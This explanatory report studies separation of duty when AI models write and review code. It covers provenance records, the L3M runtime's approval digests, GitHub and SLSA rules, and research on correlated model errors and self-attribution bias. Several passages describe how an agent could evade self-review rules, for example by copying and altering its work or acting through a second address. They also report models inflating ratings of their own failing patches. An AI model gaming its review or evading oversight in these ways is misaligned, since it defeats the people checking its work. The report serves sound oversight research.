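The narrow target leaves gaps. If A writes a ten-page policy and B corrects one spelling mistake, the correction creates a new version with B as its author. A may then publish that version, although A wrote almost all of it. The 1990 label had the same gap. Sulpovar and colleagues acknowledge that the current specification names one author per version and does not record who wrote which lines, which they expect a later revision to do. A can also publish the text if B saves it as a new document, because the copy starts a new version history with B as author. ContextNest has a field for naming a document's sources, but the publishing rule does not use it.

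The record is hard to falsify afterwards. Each version's digest covers its content, author, time and the previous digest, so a later change to any of these breaks the chain. This protects the recorded name from alteration but doesn't establish that it identifies an independent party. A principal is typically an email address, and the specification leaves the identity of agents to future work. One model could therefore draft a document through one address and publish it through another. Sulpovar and colleagues' experiments measured how reliably and efficiently agents retrieved the right documents, not whether a second approver catches mistakes.

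### L3M: approval tied to exact bytes

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents a runtime, software that runs agents and controls what they can do. Its principle is that no party that can author an effect may also authorise it. The paper compares this to W^X, a memory protection under which a program may write to a region of memory or execute what is there, but not both.

The simplest example is a Makefile, a file of commands for building a program. An agent may edit the Makefile, but only a human can approve it. On approval, L3M computes a digest of the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls, and stores the digest where no agent can write. It then runs the Makefile only while the bytes still match, so if an agent changes even a space, a human has to approve the file again. The digest leaves out the source code that the Makefile compiles, so the human has approved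 only how the program is built, and the agent can keep changing the code without a new approval.

L3M also supports a split between a builder and a runner. The builder can write and compile source code but has no authority to run the finished program. The runner can run the program but cannot alter it or its source. A parent agent hands the program over by digest, so the runner receives exactly the bytes that the parent approved. The main threat is a hijacked agent, such as one that has read a web page containing hidden malicious instructions. A hijacked builder can produce a harmful program, but the program does nothing until somebody hands it over. A hijacked runner can misuse only the program it was given. The split is incomplete because compiling can itself execute code, which the builder's sandbox has to contain.

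The runtime enforces these limits at a level below the model. Every operation on files, the network or other programs needs a token, and L3M issues tokens only for powers that the agent's grant includes. Text that persuades a model to attempt an operation therefore can't give it the token. Human approval of Makefiles applies to every agent in the system, whereas the split between builder and runner applies only if somebody chooses to set it up. For builds in containers, L3M also has to assume that the container software carries out the plan it receives.

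The runner executes the program, but the pattern doesn't require it or anyone else to check the code for mistakes. The builder and runner can also be the same model, because L3M gives grants to named agents, not to weights. Sharing a model matters little for containing an agent that a malicious web page has taken over, since the other agent may never see the page, but it is a serious weakness when the aim is to find errors that both copies would overlook.

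L3M does have a model that reviews individual actions. Before an agent does something that the runtime can neither undo nor limit in advance, a reviewer without tools judges the request. The reviewer is a smaller model by default, or the agent's own model if the user has not configured one. In a test on 37 programming tasks, Claude Opus 5 did the work and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed its shell commands. About 90% of the commands were ultimately judged "safe", and about 6% led the agent to use a safer tool. Review increased model calls by roughly 85%. The agent solved 41.7% of tasks within three attempts without review, and 40.5% or 43.2% with it, depending on how the system settled disagreements. Eisenach and colleagues do not consider these differences statistically significant. The test measured whether review interfered with the work, not how many harmful commands it stopped or whether a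 reviewer with the same weights as the agent would have done worse.

A digest suits L3M because its usual error does little harm when checking whether an approval still holds. In practice, comparing digests almost never treats different files as the same, but it constantly treats trivially edited files as different, which only means that somebody has to look at the file again. The same error is more serious when checking whether an author may act as reviewer, because it allows an author to review a trivially edited copy of their own work. An organisation may therefore need a separate test of sameness for each check.

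### One function and five tests

Suppose model A writes this function in Python to average a list of marks:

```
def average(marks):
    total = 0
    for mark in marks:
        total = total + mark
    return total / len(marks)
```

It has a fault. If the list is empty, the function divides by zero and the program stops. A programmer copies the function into a new file, and an editing tool renames the function and its variables but leaves the steps alone. Model B then paraphrases it:

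```
def mean_score(scores):
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

The fault is still there, and the programmer now asks A to review the new file. Whether the rule bars A depends on how the organisation decides whether two pieces of code are the same target.

An identifier test compares names, in this case file paths. The copy has a new path that A has never acted on, so A may review the copy as soon as the programmer makes it.

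A digest test compares exact bytes. If the system takes a digest of each function, the copy matches the original. A digest of the whole file would not match if the original file contained anything else. After the renaming, neither kind of digest matches.

A lineage test follows recorded steps, as the course system does. It traces B's version back through the renaming and the copy to A if the logs include each step and its input. If the programmer pasted the function from the clipboard into a file that the system treated as new, the test traces it only to the programmer. The test can also identify too many ancestors. A coding agent may read forty files before it writes one, and if each reading counts as a "used" edge, every author of those files becomes an ancestor of the result. In principle, a path could also run through training if B had learned from code that A wrote, but file histories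 do not record that.

A similarity test compares wording. One simple measure splits each function into its distinct symbols and words, and divides the number that both contain by the number that appear in either. The original and the renamed version each have 16, of which they share 12, so the score is 12 out of 20, or 0.60. If the measure ignores the choice of names, the two match completely. B's version has 10 symbols and words and shares 7 with the original, for a score of 7 out of 19, or about 0.37. Now take a function that A had nothing to do with and that calculates something else:

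```
def peak_rate(readings):
    return max(readings) / len(readings)
```

It also scores 7 out of 19, so no threshold on this measure can catch B's paraphrase without also catching the unrelated function. Better measures exist, and longer functions give them more to compare, but any threshold will let some paraphrases through or wrongly bar some reviewers.

A behaviour test checks whether the two functions do the same thing. They return the same average for ordinary lists of whole numbers and fail in the same way on an empty list, so this test bars A. It would also bar A from reviewing an averaging function that someone else had written independently. If B had fixed the empty-list failure, the two functions would behave differently, and A could review the code even though it otherwise followed A's method.

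| Test | Bars A from the copy? | After the renaming? | After B's paraphrase? | Record needed | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | No | No | No | Every path on which A has acted | Misses copies; still bars A from a file that others have completely rewritten |
| Digest | Yes, if taken per function | No | No | A digest of every function A has written | Misses any edit; matches short standard passages that people write independently |
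| Recorded lineage | Yes, if logged | Yes, if logged | Yes, if logged | Every copy and edit, with its inputs | Loses A at one unlogged step; can bar authors whose files an agent only read |
| Textual similarity | Yes | Depends on the measure and threshold | Probably not | The text of everything A has written | Misses thorough paraphrases; bars A from unrelated code with similar wording |
| Same behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as testing can show | Working copies of A's functions, with test inputs | Bars A from independent work that does the same job; releases A after a small repair |

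Barring A seems right in this example, because A overlooked the empty list when it wrote the function and might well overlook it again in review. Recorded lineage and behaviour would both bar A, but lineage is more practical because it needs no judgement about what the code does. Lineage misses unlogged copies, so an organisation could run a similarity check on new files whose recorded history begins abruptly and ask a person to look at the close matches.

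If a match on any one test bars A from reviewing, the rule stops more authors from reviewing their own work but also excludes more suitable reviewers. If all five tests must match, changing the file name is enough to let A review. The choice also depends on who might want to evade the rule. A programmer may rename variables for clarity, but an agent trying to approve its own work could copy and alter that work to avoid a match. The lineage record is useful against such an agent only if the agent can neither write to the record nor work without being recorded.

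### Why no program can always decide sameness of behaviour

The behaviour test comes closest to what people mean by "the same function", but no program can carry it out in every case. Suppose a programmer had a tool, Same, that could always determine correctly whether two programs behave alike on every input. To find out whether any program M ever stops, she could write a program P that runs M and then returns 0, and a program Q that returns 0 immediately, and use Same to compare them. If M stops, P and Q behave alike, but if M runs for ever, they differ because P never returns anything. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it stops, so Same cannot exist.

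The proof rules out a tool that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out comparing a particular pair. A person can compare the two averaging functions in a minute, and several partial tests are available.

The simplest test is to run both functions on the same inputs. Any difference in output proves that the functions differ, but matching outputs show only that they agree on the inputs tested. If B had repaired the fault and the test inputs contained no empty list, the functions would pass as identical. Somebody also has to decide how closely the outputs must match. In recent versions of Python, the built-in `sum` adds decimal fractions more accurately than a loop does, so the two averages can differ in the last digit, and a test that required an exact match would then release A.

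A program can also strip out names and layout and compare the remaining structure. A match is strong evidence that the functions behave alike, but this comparison finds none here because B's version has no loop. For some restricted kinds of code, such as loop-free code that works on fixed-size numbers, software can check equivalence across every possible input. For other pairs, a person or a model may find a proof of equivalence, which a computer can then check.

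All of these methods will sometimes leave a pair undecided, and the organisation has to choose beforehand how to treat such pairs. If it treats them as the same, A cannot review them and somebody else has to. If it treats them as different, an author can escape the rule by making the code hard to compare.

### From one line to a whole repository

Even with a perfect test, the organisation would still have to decide how much to compare at a time. For example, a repository (the full collection of a project's files) might have 20,000 lines in 400 files, and model A might have written one line in each of 40 files. Model A would be barred from reviewing the whole repository if the target is the repository, 40 files (10%) if the target is a file, and 40 lines (0.2%) if the target is a line.

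The repository is too large a unit because A's one line in a date formatter is little evidence of how well A can review the payment code. Where one model writes most of the code, this unit requires a different model or a person to review every change. That may be a good policy, but a team can state it directly without a history record.

A single line is too small a unit because faults often lie in how lines work together. In the averaging function, no line is wrong by itself, but the division fails on an empty list because no earlier line handles that case. If B changes only the last line, a rule about lines lets A review that change against the four lines above it, which A wrote. Line records are also easy to disturb, because a tool that reformats a file can become the last editor of every line in it. A digest test on single lines would often match by accident, since lines such as `return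 0` appear in many programs.

A unit between these extremes has to group work done for the same purpose. For the averaging function, it could be the function, its tests and any other code changed for that purpose. This is a domain in Colantonio and colleagues' sense, but much smaller than the ones they recommended for a company. Their warning about complexity still applies, because somebody has to draw the boundary. A pull request can provide one, since it already groups the changes for one task. But if a later pull request moves A's function to another file, the boundary moves too, and the rule needs lineage to connect the old boundary to the new one.

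The choice of unit also limits which records can be used to apply the rule. *Requirements of a Provenance Model* notes that a system may keep provenance for single database entries, files or whole collections of files, and that the provenance's usefulness depends heavily on the level of detail. A team that records the author of every line can later combine those records to apply a rule about functions or files, but if it records only one author per file version, as ContextNest does for documents, it cannot work out who wrote each line.

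## Pull requests written and reviewed by AI on GitHub: who counts as the same actor

An organisation often cannot tell from GitHub whether model A has worked on a piece of code before, because the site records a login for each action, and a login may stand for a person, an agent product or both.

To open a pull request, someone changes the code on a branch, which is a separate copy, and asks to merge the changes into the main branch. GitHub shows the changes line by line. Reviewers can comment on particular lines, request changes or approve, and the author can add commits in response. Administrators can require a set number of approvals before anyone can merge into the main branch. With that requirement, opening a pull request corresponds to entering an invoice, approving it to verifying the invoice, and merging it to paying the invoice.

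### How often AI products review AI-written changes

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, counted AI reviews of AI-written pull requests in public projects, using a dataset of agent activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. They could not identify authors by login alone, because some agents use generic bot accounts and others work under their user's login. They therefore looked for traces that a particular product leaves. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, adds a line naming Claude as co-author, and OpenAI's Codex adds a link to its web page. For some products, such as the coding agent Devin, a login that only the vendor controls was enough. A branch name was never enough, since any user can start a branch name with "codex/". This test removed 38% of the 4,563,819 candidate pull requests and left 2,830,284 written by agents.

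Of these, 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one review by an AI product. The product that wrote the request also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, with 4,773 requests counted in both groups. Almost all of these reviews are recent. In the dataset, requests with a same-product review rose from 40 in the first quarter of 2025 to 57,080 in the third, and requests with a review by another product rose from 57 to 25,492.

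The totals mostly reflect GitHub's Copilot, which wrote 166,442 of the 208,145 requests with a same-product review, or 80%. Copilot reviewed 95.7% of the AI-reviewed requests it wrote. The equivalent share was 54.1% for Codex, 0.5% for Claude Code (10 of 2,052 requests), and zero for the code editor Cursor. Self-review may be more common among Claude Code users than this figure suggests, because GitHub receives no record of the review when a programmer follows Anthropic's writer and reviewer pattern on their own machine before opening the request.

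Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that three of the four products they could compare commented more on their own pull requests than on those of other products. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own requests and 1.49 on those of other products, Devin left 1.80 and 1.09, and Amazon Q left 8.08 and 4.94. Codex showed almost no difference (0.89 and 0.91). One might expect fewer comments on a product's own requests if products were lenient towards their own work, but the gaps came mainly from a minority of requests with very many comments, and the requests differed in size, language and project. Such differences can affect reviews even when the reviewer stays the same. CodeRabbit, a product that only reviews, labelled 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's requests as suggestions to restructure working code, against 10.5% on Copilot's.

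Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also did not measure whether the comments were correct or whether the merged code failed later, so more comments may mean more faults caught or more false alarms. They looked only at reviews by AI products and could not tell whether a person had reviewed the same pull request. Their totals are lower bounds because they exclude agents whose traces someone removed.

### Five choices of actor

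If GitHub applied the looser reading of object-based separation of duty, under which the author of a pull request may not review it, the number of reviews it disallowed would depend on who counts as the same actor.

If each session counts as a separate actor, the rule bars a review only when the session that wrote the change also reviews it. It would block none of the reviews from a product that starts a new session for each one. GitHub's public records do not identify sessions.

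If each account counts as one actor, the rule compares logins. An agent may open a pull request under its user's login while a review product from the same company comments under a bot's login. The rule would treat them as two actors even if one model did both jobs. The rule would also stop the user from approving the request, which seems right because the agent was working for that user. The study does not report how many reviews came from the author's own login.

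If each product counts as one actor, the rule bars a product from reviewing pull requests it wrote, as happened on 208,145 requests. Another product also reviewed 4,773 of these. The other 203,372, or 82% of all the requests that had an AI review, would have no AI review left.

Treating each company as one actor barely changes the count, because only 117 of the pull requests reviewed by another product involved two products from one vendor, such as Google's Jules and Gemini Code Assist. But Microsoft owns GitHub and has invested heavily in OpenAI. If an organisation treated Copilot and Codex as one actor for that reason, the rule would also bar 22,886 of the 47,259 pairings of an author with a reviewer from another product, or 48%.

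If the actor is the underlying model, nobody can count the barred reviews, because public records rarely name the model. This definition cuts across products and companies, so it is not the widest of the five choices. Copilot can run models from several developers, including OpenAI. When Copilot reviews its own work, two different models may be involved. When Copilot reviews a pull request from Codex, the most common pairing across products, the same model may have done both. A rule about products could forbid the first review and allow the second, although the reviewer in the second is more likely to share the author's blind spots.

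| Actor | Requests whose AI review the rule would bar | What the public data show |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Those reviewed in the conversation that wrote them | No session identifiers |
| Account | Those reviewed under the author's login | Logins, but a person and an agent may share one |
| Product | At least 208,145 | The product, if it left a trace |
| Company | Up to 117 more, or many more if investments count | The vendor, but not which ties matter |
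| Model | Unknown | Usually nothing |

Simon and Zurko conceded that their Adage toolkit could not identify all of a person's logins, but they assumed that each login belonged to only one user. That assumption fails with AI, because several models may act through one login in turn, and one model may act through the logins of several companies. An administrator who is unsure which logins belong to an employee can ask the employee or check personnel files. To find out which logins use the same model, the administrator has to ask the vendors, who may not disclose which model handled a given request and may change the model without notice.

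Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that a commit does not name the session, model or tools that produced it. Better records would help, and they propose a signed record that links each commit to the sessions behind it. Both work for JFrog, which sells software for managing code releases. The record must include a session identifier and the name and version of the agent product, but the fields for the model requested and the model actually used are optional. An organisation could therefore always apply the rule to sessions and products, but could apply it to models only where somebody had filled in those fields. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a signature shows that nobody has altered a record since signing, but not that the record is true or complete. Their paper describes a design and does not report on its use.

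### Whether a comment counts as an action

The 208,145 same-product reviews include comments as well as formal decisions. Most of them cannot have satisfied an approval requirement, because Copilot wrote and reviewed 80% of the pull requests involved, and GitHub did not let Copilot's approvals count until September 2026, after the period studied. Where a repository required approval, someone else still had to give it.

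Under the strict reading, if a comment counts as an action, a reviewer who has commented may not comment on the repaired version or approve it. If a comment does not count as an action, the reviewer may do both. The second choice is more practical, and it is easy to defend when the comment only points out a problem, since such a comment does not change code or allow anyone to merge.

Two kinds of comment are harder to dismiss. If the author accepts a reviewer's replacement lines unchanged, the reviewer has written part of the code. A comment may also influence the person who gives the formal approval. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. GitHub says this assessment alone does not count towards merge requirements, but a busy colleague could approve the pull request because of it.

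An organisation could record every comment, count an accepted suggestion as writing, and bar authors from approving changes but not from commenting on them. A model could then check its own work as often as its user liked, but could not approve a change once it included lines the model had suggested. This would not stop a colleague from relying on the author's favourable comment, so the display should at least show that the comment came from the author.

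### The written rules of GitHub and SLSA

GitHub does not let people approve their own pull requests. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* extends this rule to a person who assigned the work to Copilot, while its *Review output from Copilot* says that such a person's approval "won't count toward the required number" and that another reviewer must approve. GitHub thus treats the person who asked for the change much like its author, even though Copilot wrote the code. This sensibly protects against fraud, because otherwise an employee could ask an agent to write a harmful change and then approve it as an independent reviewer.

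An earlier setting addressed the reverse case, in which a user opens a pull request and a script written by the same user approves it. GitHub Actions, which runs scripts automatically, made this possible. GitHub (2022) added an option to block such approvals but left them allowed by default to avoid breaking existing workflows.

Approvals by Copilot are off by default. Enterprise administrators can keep them off everywhere or let each organisation decide. Organisation administrators can turn them on for all or some repositories, or let each repository decide. Repository administrators can also choose which files Copilot may approve. Once approvals are on, GitHub counts Copilot's approval towards the required number. The announcement includes no exception for changes written by Copilot's own coding agent, and five days earlier GitHub had extended full automatic reviews to those changes. In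 a repository that requires one approval, an employee could therefore apparently ask Copilot for a change, and Copilot could write and approve it without a second person needing to see it, even though the employee's own approval would not count. To prevent this, an administrator could leave Copilot's approvals off or require a second approval from a person.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a security standard for producing software. At its highest level for source code, SLSA's *Source* requires at least two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch. A trusted person is a human authorised by the organisation, and the two may be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. Because only humans count, the standard doesn't need to determine whether the same model wrote and reviewed a change. If Copilot opens a pull request, two people have to approve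 it, and one of them may be the person who asked for the change.

The standard allows exceptions for a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates a project's outside components, if no one person can influence the robot's identity or codebase. A vendor's coding agent might meet that wording, since its users cannot alter its code. But a single user can steer it with a written request, which is the kind of one-person control that two-party review should prevent. An organisation that exempts a coding agent would give up most of the protection that review provides.

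SLSA also requires reviewers to approve the final version, including changes made during the review, and code that has passed review in one repository or branch normally needs review again in another. SLSA's weak point is that a person who submits an agent's code under their own login counts as one of the two required people, even if they have not read it.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

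Barring a model from reviewing its own work reduces errors only if the replacement reviewer catches mistakes that the first model missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models differ in their mistakes. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public set of benchmark results, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

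When both models in a pair were wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, which usually had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. The models plainly did not err independently, although the random baseline is somewhat low because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and even unrelated models would tend to choose them.

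Whether two models came from the same company made less difference to their errors than one might hope. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both got wrong, and coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a company added nearly 7 points and sharing a base architecture added nearly 8. More accurate models also gave the same wrong answer more often, even when Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

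Comparing two models' wrong answers could help identify whether they should count as the same actor. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Agreement this close does not prove that the two models share weights, but it would give an administrator good reason not to count them as independent reviewers.

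Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1% even if their errors are unrelated, so they match on 82%. An older measure, error consistency, counts only the agreement beyond this level:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

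If the two models match on 91% of questions, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to factor in the models' confidence in each option.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. In a separate test, nine model judges marked written answers without an answer key, and they gave higher marks to models that resembled them. This held for every judge after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being marked, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. A judge from another company may therefore still be lenient towards a model that makes the same mistakes.

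*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) later found similar evidence in forecasting. It compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events with known outcomes, and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations probably overstate how many flaws the models share. If three sensible forecasters each gave a 50% chance to every event, their errors would match perfectly because the outcomes were the same for all of them.

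Separate runs of the same model make correlated but not identical errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.679 between such runs, across four model families. A standard formula, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), converts N forecasters with error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones. At this correlation, ten runs are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and two runs to about 1.2. If code review behaved similarly, a second session of the model that wrote the pull request would add something, but far less than a second independent reviewer would.

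### Evidence from reviews of code and documents

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, ran a test closer to pull request review than multiple-choice questions and forecasts are. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 items in Korean (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), and five errors were planted in each. The reviewers were GPT-5.4, two Gemini models and fresh sessions of Claude Opus 4.6.

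One review by a fresh session of Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by fresh sessions of Claude found 64 (42.7%). The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, with its difference from the author adding little. On the 29 items where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant.

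Results also varied a good deal between runs. Three rounds of review by fresh Claude sessions found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used one of the more successful combinations. On code alone, GPT-5.4 found slightly more errors than the author's model but raised more false alarms, so it did slightly worse on a score that accounts for both (37.2% against 40.7%).

According to Song's logs, the model that wrote the items also planted the errors. A model can recognise an error it inserts on request, at least when it inserts it. The faults that matter most for self-review are those the author never noticed, and there may be few of these among the planted errors. The experiment could therefore make same-model review look better than it is.

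Comparisons of this kind also need repeated runs. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), reviewers from two model families examined the same commit, and each reported problems that the other did not. The paper warns against attributing this to model family, because nobody had measured how much two runs of the same model would differ. In Song's data, two fresh sessions of Claude shared on average only about 52% of their combined findings. Claude and GPT-5.4 shared 46%, so most of the difference between the two models' findings would probably have appeared between two runs of one model.

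Reviewers cannot detect some faults without the right information. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a function that used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. The code was tidy and logically sound, but nothing in it stated which method the business used. In all five review runs, the reviewer judged the method correct. When four models from three families reviewed five faults of this type without a specification, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and the subject. Changing the model helped detect some of these faults, but for others the reviewer needs to see the requirement.

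### How many faults get through

The number of faults that escape review depends on how often the author makes them and how often the reviewer misses them:

escaped defects = defect rate × reviewer's miss rate on that author's defects

A reviewer's miss rate on other people's code does little to predict its miss rate on work by an author with the same blind spots. Let s be the share of the author's faults that the reviewer is bound to miss because it has the same blind spots, and let u be its miss rate on the rest. Its total miss rate is then s + (1 − s)u.

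As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty. A second session of the author's model shares half of the author's blind spots and misses a fifth of the other faults, so it misses 60 faults (50 + 0.2 × 50). A different model that is equally careful shares 30% of those blind spots and misses 44 faults. A weaker model shares 20% but misses 60% of the other faults, for a total of 68. A different model can therefore be a worse reviewer than the author's own model if it is less able.

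In an experiment reported in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both since superseded. Each model wrote a solution to every problem, then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's without running the code. The reviewer returned either the original draft or a corrected version, and the researchers used hidden tests to check whether the returned program worked.

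GPT-5.5 failed 33 of the 116 problems, a defect rate of 28.4%. When it reviewed its own drafts, it repaired 21 of the 33 and left 12, a miss rate of 36%. Reviewing the same drafts, Claude repaired 26 and left 7, a miss rate of 21%. After review, 10.3% of all the programs were still defective with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer and 6.0% with Claude. The difference is only five programs, which could be due to chance or to Claude being the stronger programmer.

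The formula leaves out the damage a reviewer can do to sound work. The table adds the drafts that worked before the review and failed after it.

| Author | Reviewer | Faulty drafts | Faults left after review | Working drafts broken | Final failures out of 116 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 33 | 12 | 6 | 18 (15.5%) |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 33 | 7 | 5 | 12 (10.3%) |
| Claude | Claude | 10 | 7 | 3 | 10 (8.6%) |
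| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 7 | 13 | 20 (17.2%) |

Claude and GPT-5.5 each repaired three of the ten faulty programs among Claude's drafts, but GPT-5.5 broke 13 working ones and Claude broke 3. If each model counts as one actor, object-based separation of duty would bar Claude from reviewing its own drafts and allow GPT-5.5 to review them, and failures would double from 10 to 20. Claude's drafts also had 10 failures without any review, fewer than GPT-5.5's drafts had after review by either model.

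Much of this damage came from letting the reviewer replace the draft. Xiang and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.5 sometimes discarded a sound approach and started again, and they suggest asking a reviewer to decide first whether the draft needs any change. In an ordinary pull request the reviewer objects and the author decides what to do, so some of the 13 working programs would probably have survived. Running the tests on both versions before accepting a rewrite would have saved any working program whose rewrite failed them.

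## The same code patch judged as a model's own work and as someone else's

When another company's model takes over a review, the new reviewer has different skills and blind spots as well as no earlier part in the work. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers can give the same model the same patch (a proposed code change) and vary only whether the conversation presents it as the model's own work or someone else's. If most of the trouble with self-review comes from self-attribution bias, a model's leniency towards work presented as its own, an organisation could bar the session that wrote a change from reviewing it and still let the same model review it in another session.

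### One patch in three places

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. They varied whether the conversation made a patch look like the model's own work and, separately, whether the model had actually written it. A model could therefore be shown its own patch as someone else's work, or the reverse.

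In the same-turn condition, the model writes a patch and rates it in one reply. In the previous-turn condition, the patch appears in the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the fresh-context condition, the baseline, the user starts a new conversation by supplying the patch and asking for a rating. The researchers presented someone else's patch as the model's own by inserting it into the record of the model's earlier reply.

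The coding tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues. Khullar and colleagues chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be plausible. Each model wrote one patch per issue and rated its correctness out of 10. The researchers used the project tests included with each issue to check whether the patch worked.

### Why inflated ratings of wrong patches matter most

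Khullar and colleagues used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that the reviewer rates a randomly chosen working patch higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect reviewer scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0.5.

The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch was in a previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. This means the reviewer ranked about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in a fresh context, compared with about 8 when the patch was in a previous turn and 11 in the same turn.

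Rating every patch too highly by the same amount would not have lowered these AUROC scores. Suppose a reviewer gives two working patches 7 and 9 and two failing patches 3 and 5. If every rating rises by one point, the order stays the same, and a team can correct for the optimism by raising its pass mark from 6 to 7. But if only the failing patches' ratings rise, to 6 and 8, one of the four working-failing pairs is in the wrong order, and the AUROC drops from 1 to 0.75. No pass mark can then separate the two kinds, because a failing patch has an 8 and a working one has a 7.

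When GPT-5 rated its own patches as its own work, its ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. The bias was therefore stronger on the patches that needed review, since the working ones would have been safe to merge without it.

Models were also lenient when judging how risky their own code and other actions were, as an earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, had reported. Khullar and colleagues think intent is a very unlikely explanation for what they found. They warn that such leniency, which can look from the outside like collusion between an author and a reviewer, is not decisive evidence of a plot. The finding therefore bears more on separation of duty as a guard against error than as a guard against fraud.

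### Telling the model who wrote the patch

Khullar and colleagues had models rate patches with security flaws, always in a fresh context. The user said that the model had written the patch, said that somebody else had, or did not mention an author. For any one model, the average ratings in these three cases typically stayed within half a point out of 10 of each other. The ratings changed much more when the patch appeared in the conversation as something the model had just produced.

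When the researchers placed another model's patch in the reviewer's earlier turn, the inflation was usually weak or absent, so the patch's position was not enough by itself either. Khullar and colleagues infer that the model in some way recognises its own answer. The experiments do not settle how much of the effect came from the steps that led up to the patch and how much from the model seeing the patch twice, a question raised by a reader of their online post, also called *Self-Attribution Bias*.

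Later studies suggest that stated authorship does have a small effect. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to score sets of story elements on a scale from 1 to 7. The same set scored 0.43 points higher on average when labeled "your own selection" than when credited to another language model, and the difference went in the same direction for all ten models. This is about 7% of the scale, close to the half point in 10 that Khullar and colleagues considered minor. On research proposals scored from 1 to 10, the labels changed the overall score by only 0.2 points, and they lowered the score for feasibility.

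In its system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a test of whether models favour transcripts labelled as Claude's. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of that report, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 favoured them by less than 0.2 points out of 10, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. Labels can matter more when a model has to defend an answer. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often on average when the researchers presented a counterargument as the model's own earlier output. None of these tests used code. Leaving the author's name out of a review request is easy, but on this evidence it would remove only a small part of the bias.

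Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do when it judged code for risk, and found no consistent effect on the bias. This makes sense if the bias comes from the contents of the conversation, because the extra reasoning starts from the same conversation. In some cases longer reasoning weakened the bias, perhaps because it made the conversation less like one in which the model had just written the patch.

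### Errors that a model corrects only when they come from outside

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it cannot recognize the error or because nothing prompts it to check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. A model will usually object if a user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, but if the same statement is in its own unfinished reply, it often completes the reply without correcting it. Lack of knowledge cannot explain this failure in a model that corrects the user's error.

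Tsui called the gap the self-correction blind spot and defined it as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 20% of the time when the error is in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models and three sets of problems, from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. For Claude Sonnet 4 it was 41.4%.

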